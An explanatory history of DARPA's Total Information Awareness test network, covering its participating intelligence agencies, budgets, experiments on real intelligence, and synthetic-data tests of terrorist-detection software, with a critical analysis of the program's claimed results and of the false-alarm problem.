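# The Total Information Awareness test network: its intelligence agency nodes, experiments and data

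## How the TIA network was built and who was connected

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for experimental technology. It aimed to give intelligence analysts software for detecting terrorists and working out their plans. DARPA set up an experimental computer network where analysts could try the software on classified material. The network's main site was at the Army Intelligence and Security Command (INSCOM) at Fort Belvoir, Virginia.

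DARPA pays universities, companies and government laboratories to develop prototypes, and other agencies take over and run the ones that work. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, DARPA created the Information Awareness Office (IAO) under John Poindexter, a retired admiral, and moved several existing programs into it. These included Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD), which extracted relationships from text and looked for suspicious connections; TIDES, which translated and summarized foreign-language material; and Genoa, which helped analysts reason together about a threat. The TIA program combined such tools with commercial products and software from other parts of government in one system.

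Much of the public information about the network exists because Congress demanded it. By late 2002 the program had become a privacy controversy, and in February 2003 Congress added a provision by Senator Ron Wyden to a spending law, Public Law 108-7. The provision gave the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence 90 days to submit a joint report, or the program would lose its funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (March 2003). The report had to cover spending, schedules, likely effectiveness, the effect on privacy and the laws that governed data collection. Without a report, the President could keep the funding in place only by certifying that a report was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security.

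The result, DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), is dated May 20, the deadline. DARPA used the occasion to change "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name because the old name had suggested dossiers on US citizens, according to Nextgov's *TIA report addresses privacy concerns* (2003). In the report, DARPA was describing its own program to legislators who could end it, and it kept the details of the experiments for a classified briefing. The report's account of who was connected can be partly checked against an engineering document from 2002 and two outside reviews from 2003.

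### The Army's center and the first links

While DARPA was organizing its new office, INSCOM was developing the Information Dominance Center, later called the Information Operations Center (IOC). The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002) described the center as a "beta development and demonstration facility" for gathering, displaying, sharing and analyzing information from news media, operations and intelligence. The Army wanted it for information warfare, peacekeeping and humanitarian missions as well as counterterrorism.

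The center's budget line included little money for new analysis software. Of the $2.4 million planned for fiscal year 2002, $434,000 was for bringing new technology into intelligence analysis and the remaining $2 million was for a radar signature project. The 2003 plan had $438,000 for the analysis work and $5 million for computer network attack. The Army may have paid for analysis tools from other budget lines, but these small sums help explain why a partner with a large stock of software would appeal to the center. DARPA gained working analysts with current problems and the data to go with them, which a research agency lacks.

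The two organizations had a working link by May 2002. *Total Information Awareness Program (TIA) System Description Document (SDD)* (Mack, Bebee and colleagues, 2002) records the set-up of an experiment called Mistral on May 22 of that year. The experiment connected INSCOM with two of its subordinate organizations, the National Ground Intelligence Center and the 66th Military Intelligence unit. Mack, Bebee and their colleagues worked for Hicks and Associates and Booz-Allen and Hamilton, the contractors who designed the system.

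The connection ran over JWICS, the Defense Department's network for top-secret intelligence. Encryption devices at each site created a virtual private network (VPN), a closed channel that let its members exchange data over JWICS lines. The team used the VPN to run Groove, a commercial program in which users at different sites share files and messages in a common workspace. The analysts' workstations at the main site also held tools from Genoa for modeling a threat and preparing briefings, and the servers supporting them ran search and display software. INSCOM received an interim authority to operate the arrangement, and a similar approval covered the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). After the experiment, the team left two of the Genoa tools permanently installed.

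Mack and colleagues' network diagram shows the third Mistral site as European Command, the headquarters of US forces in Europe, but their list of results gives it as the 66th. The two entries may describe the same link, since the 66th supported US forces in Europe.

DARPA gave a more general account a year later, saying that at the start of the program it had obtained authorization to set up a VPN over one of the Defense Department's classified operational networks and to use experimental software on it. The permission to use experimental software made the network useful as a test bed. Analysts could run unfinished research software alongside live intelligence, while the VPN kept that software separate from the classified network's other users.

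DARPA dated the start of TIA to fiscal year 2003, which began in October 2002, and its budget table lists no funding for TIA in 2002. Mistral took place more than four months before that fiscal year began, so either the component programs or INSCOM must have paid for the first links. The official start date marks when TIA's own funding began.

DARPA called a site with TIA tools installed a node. By May 2003 the main node was in the IOC. DARPA placed others at subordinate INSCOM commands and at other participating organizations in the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Analysts at a node stayed at their own agencies and kept using those agencies' central systems, but they could meet analysts from elsewhere in virtual spaces that DARPA compared to internet chat rooms. This was meant to let small groups form to work on a problem without waiting for their agencies to merge databases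 or move staff.

DARPA supplied and installed the network infrastructure and software, trained the users, observed the experiments, evaluated how the tools performed and collected requests for changes. It planned to leave behind working prototypes with documentation and source code. The agencies supplied premises, staff and data, and each agency could supply only data it was already allowed to use under the laws and rules that applied to it. Contractors did most of DARPA's share of the work, and some of them worked at the nodes.

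### What the designers planned

The system description is also the best guide to what TIA's engineers wanted to build, which was much more than a VPN with shared workspaces. Mack and colleagues documented each experiment as a snapshot of the system "as built" and presented the rest of their functional model as the system "as envisioned".

In the envisioned system, analysts would log in through a web portal, and each tool would be a service that other software could call. Shared core services would handle security, messaging, data access and format conversion. Programs would look up available services in a registry. They could request a service in three ways, each more flexible than the last. A program could ask for a particular service by its identifier, a method the designers rated as ready. It could describe the technical properties of the service it wanted, which they were testing. Or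 it could state what it needed in terms of meaning and let the system find a match, which they classed as emerging research.

The network's developers scheduled its components in releases. The basic portal was due on July 1, 2002, a connection between the portal and Groove on July 22, and common security services on August 26. A further release, which would bring analysis tools into the portal, had no date. This schedule comes from a version of the document dated July 19, when only the first deadline had passed.

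The plans also covered moving releasable information between TIA's several networks, which had different levels of secrecy. This requires a "guard", a system that checks what may pass between them. Mack and colleagues discussed several existing guards and favored NetTop, an NSA design that runs separate virtual machines on one computer. They presented NetTop as an option and did not list it among the equipment at Mistral.

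The next experiment, Sirocco, was planned for August 2002 and was meant to widen the network. The plan called for five INSCOM nodes (the headquarters, the National Ground Intelligence Center and the 66th, 513th and 902nd military intelligence brigades) and at least one outside INSCOM, at a counterintelligence body with the initials JCAG. Analysts from European Command and Central Command were also to take part. As of July, the section for Sirocco's results was blank.

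It is hard to establish how much of this design existed by May 2003. DARPA had scheduled an initial architecture, a first prototype and a basic distributed infrastructure for the last three months of 2002. Its report said that tools had been installed and groups were at work, but that the infrastructure was still in development and a full prototype was not expected until fiscal year 2007. The evidence supports, at most, a functioning VPN with collaboration software and a changing set of analysis tools at that point.

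### The nine organizations

DARPA named nine organizations in connection with the network.

| Organization | What it did at the time |
|---|---|
| Army Intelligence and Security Command (INSCOM) | Ran the Army's intelligence units above the level of the field corps; host of the main node |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepted and analyzed foreign communications |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), counterterrorism task force | Analyzed terrorist threats for the Defense Department, using all kinds of intelligence |
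| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Collected intelligence abroad, mainly from human sources, and analyzed it for national leaders |
| Counterintelligence Field Activity (CIFA) | Coordinated the Defense Department's work against foreign spies and related threats |
| Strategic Command (STRATCOM) | Commanded US nuclear forces and had recently taken on space and information operations |
| Special Operations Command (SOCOM) | Trained and equipped special operations forces, with a growing part in counterterrorism |
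| Joint Forces Command (JFCOM) | Trained the armed services to operate together and tested new methods |
| Joint Warfare Analysis Center (JWAC) | Analyzed adversaries' infrastructure and other networks for military planners |

DARPA wanted intelligence, counterintelligence, military operations and policy users on the network. The list includes all of these except policy users. DARPA said it envisaged adding a national security policy organization but named none. The network therefore had no policy organization for the last stage of DARPA's planned process, in which operations and policy staff would turn analysts' competing hypotheses into options for a decision-maker.

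It is unclear how many of the nine organizations were connected. In its passage on the program's progress, DARPA wrote that nine agencies and commands had agreed to participate. In an appendix, it described the same nine as "already participating or planning to participate in the near future", without saying which were which. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), an audit from that December, uses the same either-or wording for the eight organizations other than INSCOM. The auditors may have taken the wording from DARPA, so the audit adds little independent support.

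After mentioning talks with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other civilian agencies, they added that DARPA had "not yet established any formal agreement outside of DoD". In March, the Congressional Research Service had similarly found that DARPA's dealings outside the Defense Department were informal and that its memorandum of understanding with the FBI was an unsigned draft.

This matters most for the CIA, the only one of the nine outside the Defense Department, which the Inspector General's auditors listed under "DoD Partners". Taken literally, their statement means that the CIA had no formal agreement. But if they mistakenly counted the CIA as part of the Defense Department, the statement doesn't show whether it had one. Draft directives that DARPA included in its own report suggest that the literal reading is right. In them, Poindexter wrote in April 2003 that the program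 had decided to use Defense Department intelligence bodies as test nodes, and that others in the intelligence community "may be established". A CIA node therefore seems to have been only a possibility six weeks before the report to Congress.

There is firm evidence that INSCOM and its subordinate units had a working connection. The evidence for the NSA is the network approval of May 2002, which shows that engineers had cleared a technical path but not that NSA analysts were using it. "Nine" is most safely read as the number of organizations that had agreed in some form to take part by May 2003. INSCOM alone had several nodes, so the figure is not a node count. The list is also incomplete as a record of past participants, because it omits European Command, which had a role in Mistral.

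### Budget and agreements

DARPA put TIA's own budget at $9.2 million for fiscal year 2003, $20.0 million for 2004 and $24.5 million for 2005, or about $53.8 million in total. This paid for integration, the work of joining tools into a system and trying them out. The programs that made the tools had their own budgets. EELD alone had $16.6 million in 2003, well above TIA's $9.2 million.

The separation explains why officials and critics quoted different sums in the winter of 2002–03. Edward Aldridge, the under secretary responsible for DARPA, spoke of $10 million for 2003, the original request for integration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, counted $112 million in related programs. The Congressional Research Service put the total for everything the IAO managed that year at $137.5 million, across 16 efforts including TIA. Both ways of counting are defensible, but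 counting only integration understates what it cost to get software to an analyst at a node.

The formal basis for the main node was a memorandum of agreement between DARPA and INSCOM. DARPA attached it to its report as Appendix E and intended to use it as the model for further nodes. In the HTML copy of the report on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's website, the appendix contains only a title, a note about its use as a model and three blank pages, so the agreement's terms are missing.

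Program Directive 4 of April 7, 2003, required DARPA and any government agency that joined the experiments to sign a memorandum of agreement before DARPA or its contractors handed over any TIA technology. The agency's lawyers had to review the arrangement first and send a copy of their review to the Defense Department's general counsel. The general counsel separately told every Defense Department component that hosted TIA technology to prepare a legal review of its relationship with the program.

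DARPA told Congress that Poindexter had issued these directives, but the first page of each is marked "draft" in the report. They also came almost a year after Mistral, so the rule cannot have governed the first transfers of software to INSCOM, and the "agreement" DARPA said it had with nine organizations need not have meant nine signed memoranda.

Congress had meanwhile limited expansion through Public Law 108-7, which barred the Defense Department from deploying a TIA component, or transferring one to another federal agency, without notifying Congress and obtaining specific authorization and funds. The law exempted military operations overseas and foreign intelligence directed at people who were not US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents). The exemption left room for most of the nine, but an FBI node for domestic cases would have been much harder to arrange.

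### Operational tests and component tests

DARPA tested its tools in two settings, and much of the later argument about TIA's data depends on the difference between them. In an operational test, analysts from the participating agencies used the network to work on real problems with real intelligence. The premise was that the government already had the information it needed to counter terrorism, but its analysts needed better ways to find it and work on it together.

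Component tests addressed the more contentious idea that the government would benefit from records of transactions it did not already hold, such as phone calls, travel and purchases. Researchers at universities and companies tested individual tools away from the agencies' analysts, mostly on synthetic data (invented records of imaginary people). DARPA also allowed for the use of data "legally available to the foreign Intelligence Community" in this research, and the schedule for EELD included a classified evaluation in the spring of 2004. Component tests could therefore involve real intelligence too, so the operational tests are the ones in which agency analysts used the tools on the network for their own work.

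## The experiments on real intelligence

Poindexter brought intelligence agencies into the testing early so that the software would not go unused. He said in an interview with American RadioWorks, *John Poindexter*, that he wanted to find out whether the software could pick weak signals out of a lot of noise and whether its modeling tools would help an analyst. The TIA engineers' system description also stressed realistic trials, with real data and large, complex operational settings, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008).

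### How a test worked

Operational tests started with data the host agency already had. At INSCOM, this data came from routine intelligence gathering, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General. Program Directive 2, one of the draft directives that DARPA attached to its report, is the best account of what the program's staff then did with the data. Poindexter addressed it to everyone working on TIA, including contractors.

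The staff began with a "unit test", a check that a tool worked as intended. They loaded the tool with data the agency had already collected, which they had to handle under the same rules as the agency. They could not collect or acquire data. Once the tool worked, they ran an experiment on a real intelligence problem to see whether the tool would help analysts do their jobs. If the experiment turned up something of intelligence interest, the agency's analysts decided what it was worth and whether to produce intelligence from it, and DARPA had no say in the decision.

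Suppose the tool was link-analysis software and the problem concerned prisoners from Afghanistan. TIA staff would have loaded reports that INSCOM already held and checked that the software picked out the names, places and connections in them. During the experiment, the software might have shown that two prisoners had dealt with the same person. An INSCOM analyst would have had to judge whether the connection was real and whether it mattered.

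It is less clear who operated the tools. DARPA told Congress that the agencies' operational users were conducting the experiments, and according to Program Directive 1, contractors at the nodes were there to assess the technology and give technical help. But in Program Directive 2, Poindexter wrote that DARPA and contractor staff "analyze real data with various tools to examine real problems". By his account, the researchers also worked on the intelligence themselves.

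The statements are compatible if staff and analysts worked together and the analysts kept control of anything that became intelligence. Even then, a contractor's success with a tool is weaker evidence than an analyst's that it would work in ordinary use, because someone who helped develop a tool will usually get more out of it than an analyst who has just learned to use it.

### The tools in use

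Most of the tools, including Groove, the shared workspace from the Mistral experiment, helped analysts share, read or organize material. Structured argumentation software from Genoa let an analyst set out a hypothesis, the evidence for and against it and the reasoning connecting them, so that colleagues at another agency could see where they disagreed or what evidence was missing. Poindexter, who was now overseeing the tests, had helped develop Genoa as a private consultant from 1996, according to Government Executive's *Lightning Rod* (2004).

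TIDES, the foreign-language program, supplied software for every TIA experiment, according to DARPA. It was meant to find relevant foreign material, translate and summarize it, and extract the key facts. Its researchers worked mainly on English, Chinese and Arabic. A companion program for turning speech into text was not due to deliver its first tools until 2004.

EELD's tools searched for connections between people, places and things. Existing software could recognize their names in a written report, but not how they were related. EELD was developing software to also extract the relationships and put them in a database. A search could then start from a person or place already under suspicion and follow the links outward, or look for a set of links that matched a known pattern of suspicious activity. An analyst checked whether the result had an innocent explanation.

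This was the kind of tool that worried privacy advocates. DARPA listed four programs whose search and analysis tools raised the main privacy concerns:

- EELD
- Genisys, for querying many databases as if they were one
- Scalable Social Network Analysis, for telling terrorist cells from ordinary groups
- MisInformation Detection, for spotting deliberate falsehoods in public sources

It told Congress in May 2003 that only EELD's tools were in use in TIA network tests, and only on foreign intelligence data. The published schedules are consistent with this. Genisys components were to enter TIA experiments in fiscal year 2004, and the social network program had no budget before that year. But the statement covers only tests on the network at that time. EELD's developers were also running separate trials on invented data.

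### The problems analysts worked on

DARPA named four kinds of work in its unclassified report. One was analyzing data from detainees from Afghanistan. Analysts looked for relationships among the people, places and things in the data, then for links between them and foreign intelligence from other sources. INSCOM analysts used early versions of link-analysis tools on captured data from "Afghanistan and elsewhere". DARPA thought this work had shown great promise but said it was in its early stages.

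A second group of analysts worked on Iraq, including its suspected weapons of mass destruction. DARPA sent its report to Congress two months after the US-led invasion but gave no further detail, such as what the analysts had concluded or which tools they had used. US inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons, so someone with access to the analysts' assessments could have checked them against that finding.

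The third task was to turn very large quantities of information into a picture of complex relationships. DARPA said this quickly revealed previously unknown relationships of "operational significance". It did not identify the data or say whether anyone had confirmed the relationships by other means, which matters because such a picture can make coincidences easier to notice as well as real connections.

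DARPA made its strongest claims for the experiments on automatic filtering, the remaining task. They aimed to search very large amounts of foreign intelligence and pass on only the relevant part, so that analysts had less to read. The NSA was struggling to keep up with the raw intelligence it received each day, most of it unrelated to terrorism, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). An Army information paper of January 2003, attached to DARPA's report, reported that intelligence collection at the IOC ran to hundreds of millions of events a day.

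At that volume a filter has to be extremely selective. If it passed one event in a thousand from a stream of 100 million a day, analysts would still receive 100,000 events daily. A stricter filter leaves less to read but is more likely to discard something important, and analysts never see what it discards. DARPA said analysts were adjusting the filter's settings based on the results of their later, higher-level work. That could improve the filter over time, but only at finding the kinds of material they already knew they wanted.

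### Measuring success without knowing the truth

DARPA acknowledged that it could rarely check the tools against the facts. To score a detection tool, an evaluator needs to know how many plots exist and which alarms are real. Researchers call this information ground truth. In counterterrorism, nobody knows for certain whether there is a plot until afterward. An alarm that leads nowhere may be false, or the plotters may have changed their minds. When a month passes without an alarm, there may have been no plot, or the tool may have missed one.

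DARPA therefore planned four kinds of indirect measure:

- **Technical:** how much the system processed, such as the number of documents taken in, patterns discovered, associations identified and data sources investigated.
- **Operational:** how the technology improved the way analysts approached their work.
- **Cognitive:** whether a tool gave analysts more time to think, and whether more systematic evidence supported their favorable anecdotes.
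- **Network interaction:** the different ways in which teams used the network to work together.

None of these directly measures whether the analysts reached the right answer. The technical measures are the easiest to count and perhaps the easiest to misread, since a tool that reports many false patterns scores well on "patterns discovered". Time for thinking is closer to the program's goal, but analysts who spend longer thinking can still be wrong.

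DARPA started taking these measurements in December 2002 and described them five months later as "just becoming established". It had scheduled the first version of its measurement process for early 2003 and a "midterm exam" on the metrics for that summer. The report to Congress therefore came before the program's first planned assessment.

The program also aimed to give a focused warning within an hour of a triggering event, increase analysts' information coverage tenfold, and build patterns that covered at least 90 percent of known past attacks by foreign terrorists. DARPA reported no progress figures for any of these goals. The 90 percent goal would also have needed a limit on false alarms, because a vague enough pattern can match every past attack along with a great deal of innocent activity.

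DARPA's Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment program modeled the behavior of particular terrorist groups to forecast their attacks, and these predictions could be checked against events. DARPA said it had validated several of the models with operational partners, using historical and real-time data. It published no hit rate and did not say whether this work took place on the TIA network.

### The claim of "very impressive" results

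DARPA wrote that the Defense Department believed the first filtering results were "very impressive" and had revealed information "not otherwise detected". The details were classified. In the same report, DARPA described the experiments as limited and said that they had yielded some "anecdotal views" and that the value of EELD's tools to the intelligence community was still "being established".

The filtering claim could well be true, since analysts had far more material than they could read and even a mediocre filter might have found a useful report that nobody had opened. But the public account doesn't include error rates, the number of trials or a comparison with analysts who searched the same material without the tool. "Not otherwise detected" can mean simply that nobody had looked. The result would show that the software could do something people couldn't only if experienced analysts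 had looked and failed.

DARPA made a similar claim for the collaboration software. It said analysts were becoming less hesitant to consult experts at other agencies, and that this had produced a "measurable increase" in the evidence for their positions in less time, but it did not give the measurement. It called the shared working environment the most significant objective achieved so far, and the participation of the nine organizations the most significant measure of future potential. Their participation shows that the agencies wanted to try the tools, but it is weak evidence that the tools had worked, since some of the nine may only have been planning to join.

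The outside reviews do not supply the missing information. The Inspector General's auditors examined whether DARPA had built in suitable controls for later operational use, and said of the technology only that it "could prove valuable". The National Research Council's committee wrote its history of TIA from unclassified sources and warned that the history was "possibly incomplete".

### What participants published later

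The most detailed results come from Poindexter and Robert Popp, his deputy at the IAO. *Countering Terrorism through Information and Privacy Protection Technologies* (Popp and Poindexter, 2006) describes an experiment on the threat that al Qaeda's weapons of mass destruction posed to several US cities. The analysts drew on classified intelligence, foreign news and wire-service reports. The paper does not date the experiment or name the agencies, but the use of Groove across several agencies closely matches the TIA network.

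The analysts also used SEAS, a structured argumentation tool; FastTalk, which searched foreign audio by its sounds; and Analyst Notebook, which drew charts of links. Popp and Poindexter divided the analysts' work into research (finding and preparing material), analysis (thinking about it) and production (writing reports and briefings). With the tools, the share of time spent on analysis rose from 17 to 67 percent, and half as many analysts produced five reports in the time it took to produce one manually.

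If all these figures describe the same exercise, half the staff produced five times as many reports, so each report took one-tenth of the labor. The last two columns of the table apply that ratio to the published shares, setting the total labor for one manual report at 100.

| Phase | Share of time, manual | Share of time, with tools | Implied labor per report, manual | Implied labor per report, with tools |
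|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 58% | 26% | 58 | 2.6 |
| Analysis | 17% | 67% | 17 | 6.7 |
| Production | 25% | 7% | 25 | 0.7 |

On this reading, analysts spent a much larger share of their time thinking but gave each report less than half as much thought as before. That might be fine if the five reports covered different parts of one question and shared the same analysis. It might also mean that the reports were shorter or simpler than the manual one. The experimenters also gave one figure in hours, for sharing and preparing the news and wire reports, which took 76 hours instead of 330. This 77 percent cut is close to the 78 percent fall in total research labor that the shares and the halved staff imply.

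Popp and Poindexter did not give the number of analysts, so "half as many" could mean one instead of two. They also did not say whether the manual figures came from a second team working on the same question or from a general estimate of how analysts spend their days. They concluded that the tools had allowed "more and better analysis" but did not describe how anyone judged the quality of the reports. The analysts used several tools together, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Groove was also a commercial product that an agency could have bought without DARPA. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the tools saved time on routine work, but not that the analysts understood the threat better.

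In an example from the same article, analysts had to forecast instability in two Southeast Asian countries, using software that processed more than 1.2 million documents and fed the results into a model of rebel activity. Popp and Poindexter calculated that a person would need 117 years to read all the documents at 12 minutes each, and put the saving at about $11.7 million. That figure depends almost entirely on the comparison with reading every document, which no agency would have paid people to do. Popp and Poindexter did not report whether the forecasts were accurate. The documents came from open sources, so this was not a test on classified intelligence.

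Popp and Poindexter's third example concerned the US military prison at Guantanamo Bay, where interrogators wanted help with reports from hundreds of sessions. It may overlap with the detainee work in DARPA's 2003 report, but they did not connect it to the TIA network. Analysts used software to extract names from the reports, match aliases to the same person and find links and groups. They then trained a Bayesian classifier, a program that estimates how likely a case is to belong to a category, on detainees officials had already labeled terrorists or nonterrorists. The classifier ranked the remaining detainees by how closely they resembled those labeled terrorists. The interrogators also received suggested follow-up questions, inconsistencies between detainees' stories and charts of connections.

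Popp and Poindexter reported, based on conversations with the analysts, that every detainee classified as a likely terrorist was in fact a terrorist. They called this evidence anecdotal, gave no numbers, and did not say how many terrorists the classifier had missed. Officials at Guantanamo had decided who counted as a terrorist, both for training the classifier and for checking it, so a high score would show that the software could reproduce the officials' judgments, including any mistaken ones. There was no independent answer to compare with the ranking for detainees whose status was unknown, the people on whom the interrogators most needed help.

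## The tests on synthetic data

Synthetic data gave DARPA the ground truth that its experiments on real intelligence lacked, because the researchers who created the data knew which people in it were terrorists. It also let researchers study kinds of records that law or policy kept the government from using.

### The hypothesis

In *Total Information Overload*, a 2003 interview in Technology Review, Robert Popp explained why transaction records that the government did not hold might reveal a plot. People who plan an attack have to communicate, travel and buy things, which leaves records in government, commercial and public databases. Together these records may form a "signature", a combination that points to a plot even when each part looks ordinary. The research had to show whether software could detect a signature among everyone else's records, and which databases it would appear in.

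The September 11 plot was the program's main example. According to the National Research Council, the hijackers' trail included flight training with no interest in takeoff or landing, one-way tickets bought late with cash, foreign bank deposits and phone records that connected the men. But investigators compiled this list after the attack, when they knew whose records to examine. A detector would have to find the combination beforehand, among the records of millions of people who also take flying lessons, travel by air or receive money from abroad.

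DARPA planned to have experts imagine an attack and list the transactions it would require. Analysts would then search for that pattern, rather than for anything that merely looked unusual. Popp and Poindexter argued that only this kind of search could reveal sleeper cells, whose members have no known link to a terrorist. The method would miss any plot the experts had not imagined.

### An imaginary population

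The test data came from a small research effort related to Genisys, the database program. Software agents, programs that imitate individual people, simulated about 10 million imaginary people who called one another, traveled and bought things. In May 2003, DARPA said that the simulation was producing billions of transactions. Two billion would be 200 per person, perhaps a few months of phone calls and card payments.

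The designers added patterns that looked suspicious but had innocent explanations, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging everyone who did something odd. A red team of terrorism experts then planned attacks on the United States, worked out which transactions each attack would need and put those into the database. DARPA wanted the red team's data to be "rational, innovative, and devious", and expected the attacks to become more sophisticated as the software improved. DARPA also wrote that the agents simulated terrorists, although the red team produced its data by hand. It did not explain how the two methods were related.

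In an invented example, the red team plans an attack on a ferry terminal by four men. Two will fly in to look at the terminal, the third will pay for boat-handling lessons, and the fourth will buy bomb materials from several shops. All four will call one another. The red team turns this plan into perhaps 60 records and adds them to the billions in the database. The database already contains records of families who flew to the same city and farmers who bought the same chemicals. The designers have also added records of a sailing club whose members took the same lessons, flew in together and bought solvents for their boats.

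Researchers at a university or company then try to separate the four plotters from everyone else. Their software may find the men by using the phone calls to connect the flights, lessons and purchases. It will also flag the sailing club if it accepts too loose a match, but if it requires a perfect one, it may miss the plot because one of the men paid cash.

An imaginary plotter could also resemble a real person by chance. Poindexter's Program Directive 3, another of the April 2003 drafts, called this an "extremely rare possibility" but required staff to report any case immediately. It barred them from distributing synthetic data for any purpose except developing TIA technology. Every data set and work product containing synthetic data had to carry a notice that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The rarity of the problem would depend on what counted as a resemblance. If the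 agents had realistic names, many of the 10 million would share a name with a real person, but few would also share that person's address and travel history. The notice was a sensible precaution because a report on an imaginary plot could look much like a report on a real one.

### Why false alarms were the central problem

Plotters are so rare that even very accurate software will flag mostly innocent people. To illustrate with made-up figures rather than TIA results, suppose that 100 of the 10 million people are plotters, and that a detector catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people.

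| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only about 1 percent of the people flagged are plotters, because the small error rate applies to nearly 10 million innocent people. For even half of those flagged to be plotters, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example. If an analyst needed one day to check each person on the list, 200 analysts would need about ten weeks, and new transactions would set off more alarms in the meantime.

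Popp and Poindexter replied to this criticism by saying that nobody should act on the first list. Analysts would refine their searches in stages, as submarine hunters do with sonar signals, and would see anonymous data until a legal authority found sufficient cause to go further. In the example, a second check as accurate as the first would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 10 and keep 98 of the plotters, if the errors in the two checks were unrelated.

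That condition is hard to meet. The sailing club would look suspicious to any software that relied on the same flights, lessons and purchases. A later stage helps most when it adds new information. In Popp and Poindexter's scheme, that could mean more sensitive records, so better accuracy would come partly from looking more closely at people who are nearly all innocent.

Cazares's *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* describes how threat detectors that do well in testing, such as air cargo screeners, can raise so many false alarms in use that operators ignore them or turn them off. According to Dark Reading's *Counterterrorist Data Mining Needs Privacy Protection*, the National Research Council's committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable. That objection applies to software that makes the identification itself, whereas DARPA intended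 its software to give analysts leads. The practical issue was therefore whether the list of leads would be short enough to use.

### No results in May 2003

DARPA told Congress that it was just beginning the tests on transaction patterns and had no results to report. Part of the research was about false alarms. DARPA said only research would show whether software could find such sparse evidence accurately enough for analysts to manage the later stages.

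*Data Debate* (Foley, 2003), a preview of the report to Congress, reported that Lieutenant Colonel Doug Dyer, a DARPA program manager, had already told a data privacy conference that tests so far had produced "a large number of false positives". Researchers had completed the first set of synthetic test data only the month before, so Dyer may have been describing trial runs that DARPA did not count as results, or tests of a different tool. His quoted remark includes no figure, but it suggests that the expected problem of false positives had appeared early.

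Popp and Poindexter's 2006 article was an obvious place to publish results from the tests on synthetic data, but all the experiments they described used real data. They still presented the idea about transactions as a hypothesis, and wrote that it was unrealistic to draw conclusions before the research was complete.

### EELD's fictitious cases

EELD, whose tools analysts were also using on real intelligence, had its own series of tests. Its developers scheduled the first test set for the last three months of 2001, before the IAO existed. They planned to evaluate how well the software extracted relationships, discovered links and learned patterns, first in the summer of 2002, again between April and September 2003, and finally in the spring of 2005.

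These evaluations used public material and simulated data about fictitious people. Varying the data in a controlled way let the designers see what made a case harder. Each test problem had an answer key, a description of the patterns involved and a data set with both suspicious and legitimate activity.

DARPA reported that in fiscal year 2002 EELD had shown it could extract relationships from several sets of text and distinguish relevant patterns of activity from similar legitimate ones, and that it had become better at classifying people and things by their connections. DARPA's statement that it had no results therefore seems to apply only to the transaction tests. But DARPA gave no scores for EELD either, so its claim about distinguishing patterns could be true even if the software did only slightly better than chance.

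One example of this kind of test comes from a laboratory that a contractor built for EAGLE, an Air Force program for evaluating similar software. *Expressive Threat Detection Validation Framework* (Schrag and Goldfedder, 2006) describes a generator with more than 100 settings. It created a complete imaginary world, then hid or corrupted some of the facts to produce evidence for the detection software. A separate program compared the software's answers with the original facts. The tests were planned to become harder each program year.

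| Setting | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Observable transactions | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Ratio of threat individuals to others | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |

Even the hardest level had about eight threat individuals for every 10,000 other people. In the false alarm example above, plotters are 80 times rarer. A detector could do well at every level and still produce an unusable list in a population of 10 million.

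*Performance Evaluation for Automated Threat Detection* explains how the laboratory scored the answers. Two of its measures were recall, the share of real threats that the software finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The detector in the false alarm example has a recall of 99 percent but a precision of about 1 percent, so reporting only its recall would be very misleading. The scorer also gave partial credit, for example to software that named three of the four ferry plotters. If software issued warnings as evidence arrived, its score also depended on how early each warning came.

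### What success could prove

A good score on the synthetic data would show that the software could find planted plots. It would be weaker evidence that the software could find real ones, because the designers chose both the ordinary behavior and the attacks. Real people do strange things for reasons no designer thinks of, and a plot is easier to spot in simulated data that lacks such behavior. Real plotters may also behave in ways the red team did not imagine.

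The tests could have been even easier if developers knew which patterns to look for. EELD's test problems came with descriptions of the patterns, and DARPA did not say whether developers saw them beforehand. If they did, the tests measured how well the software matched a known pattern. EELD was also working on software that would learn new patterns, and testing that software would better measure its ability to find an unexpected plot.

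Researchers could not use invented data to answer Popp's question about where a signature would appear. If the red team decided that its plotters paid by card, the evidence would be in the card records, but real plotters might pay cash, as the September 11 hijackers did for some of their tickets. Researchers could have run the same software first on the records the government would normally hold and then on all the records, to measure what the extra data added, but the result would still have depended on where the red team had put the clues.

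The Air Force laboratory's generator had similar limits after several years of work. It gave every event of a given type the same chance of appearing in the evidence. Intelligence agencies watch particular people at particular times, so the gaps in real evidence come in clusters. A detector that handles evenly scattered gaps might fail when all the missing records concern the plot's organizer. Schrag and Goldfedder recommended that the next version model how agencies collect evidence and include groups whose membership changed over time.

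DARPA said there would be "no reason to proceed" if its software could not extract terrorist signatures from the background noise even in simulated data. This was a reasonable rule, since real records would usually be messier, although a failure could also mean that the simulation was poor. But DARPA did not set a score that would count as failure, so researchers could respond to each bad result by improving the software and trying again.

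Contractors also tried one method on a real case, using public information about the September 11 hijackers. They found that several measures of the group's social network had changed significantly just before the attack. DARPA called this analysis very preliminary. It covered one group already known to be terrorists, and DARPA gave no figures for how often the same measures change in groups that do not attack.

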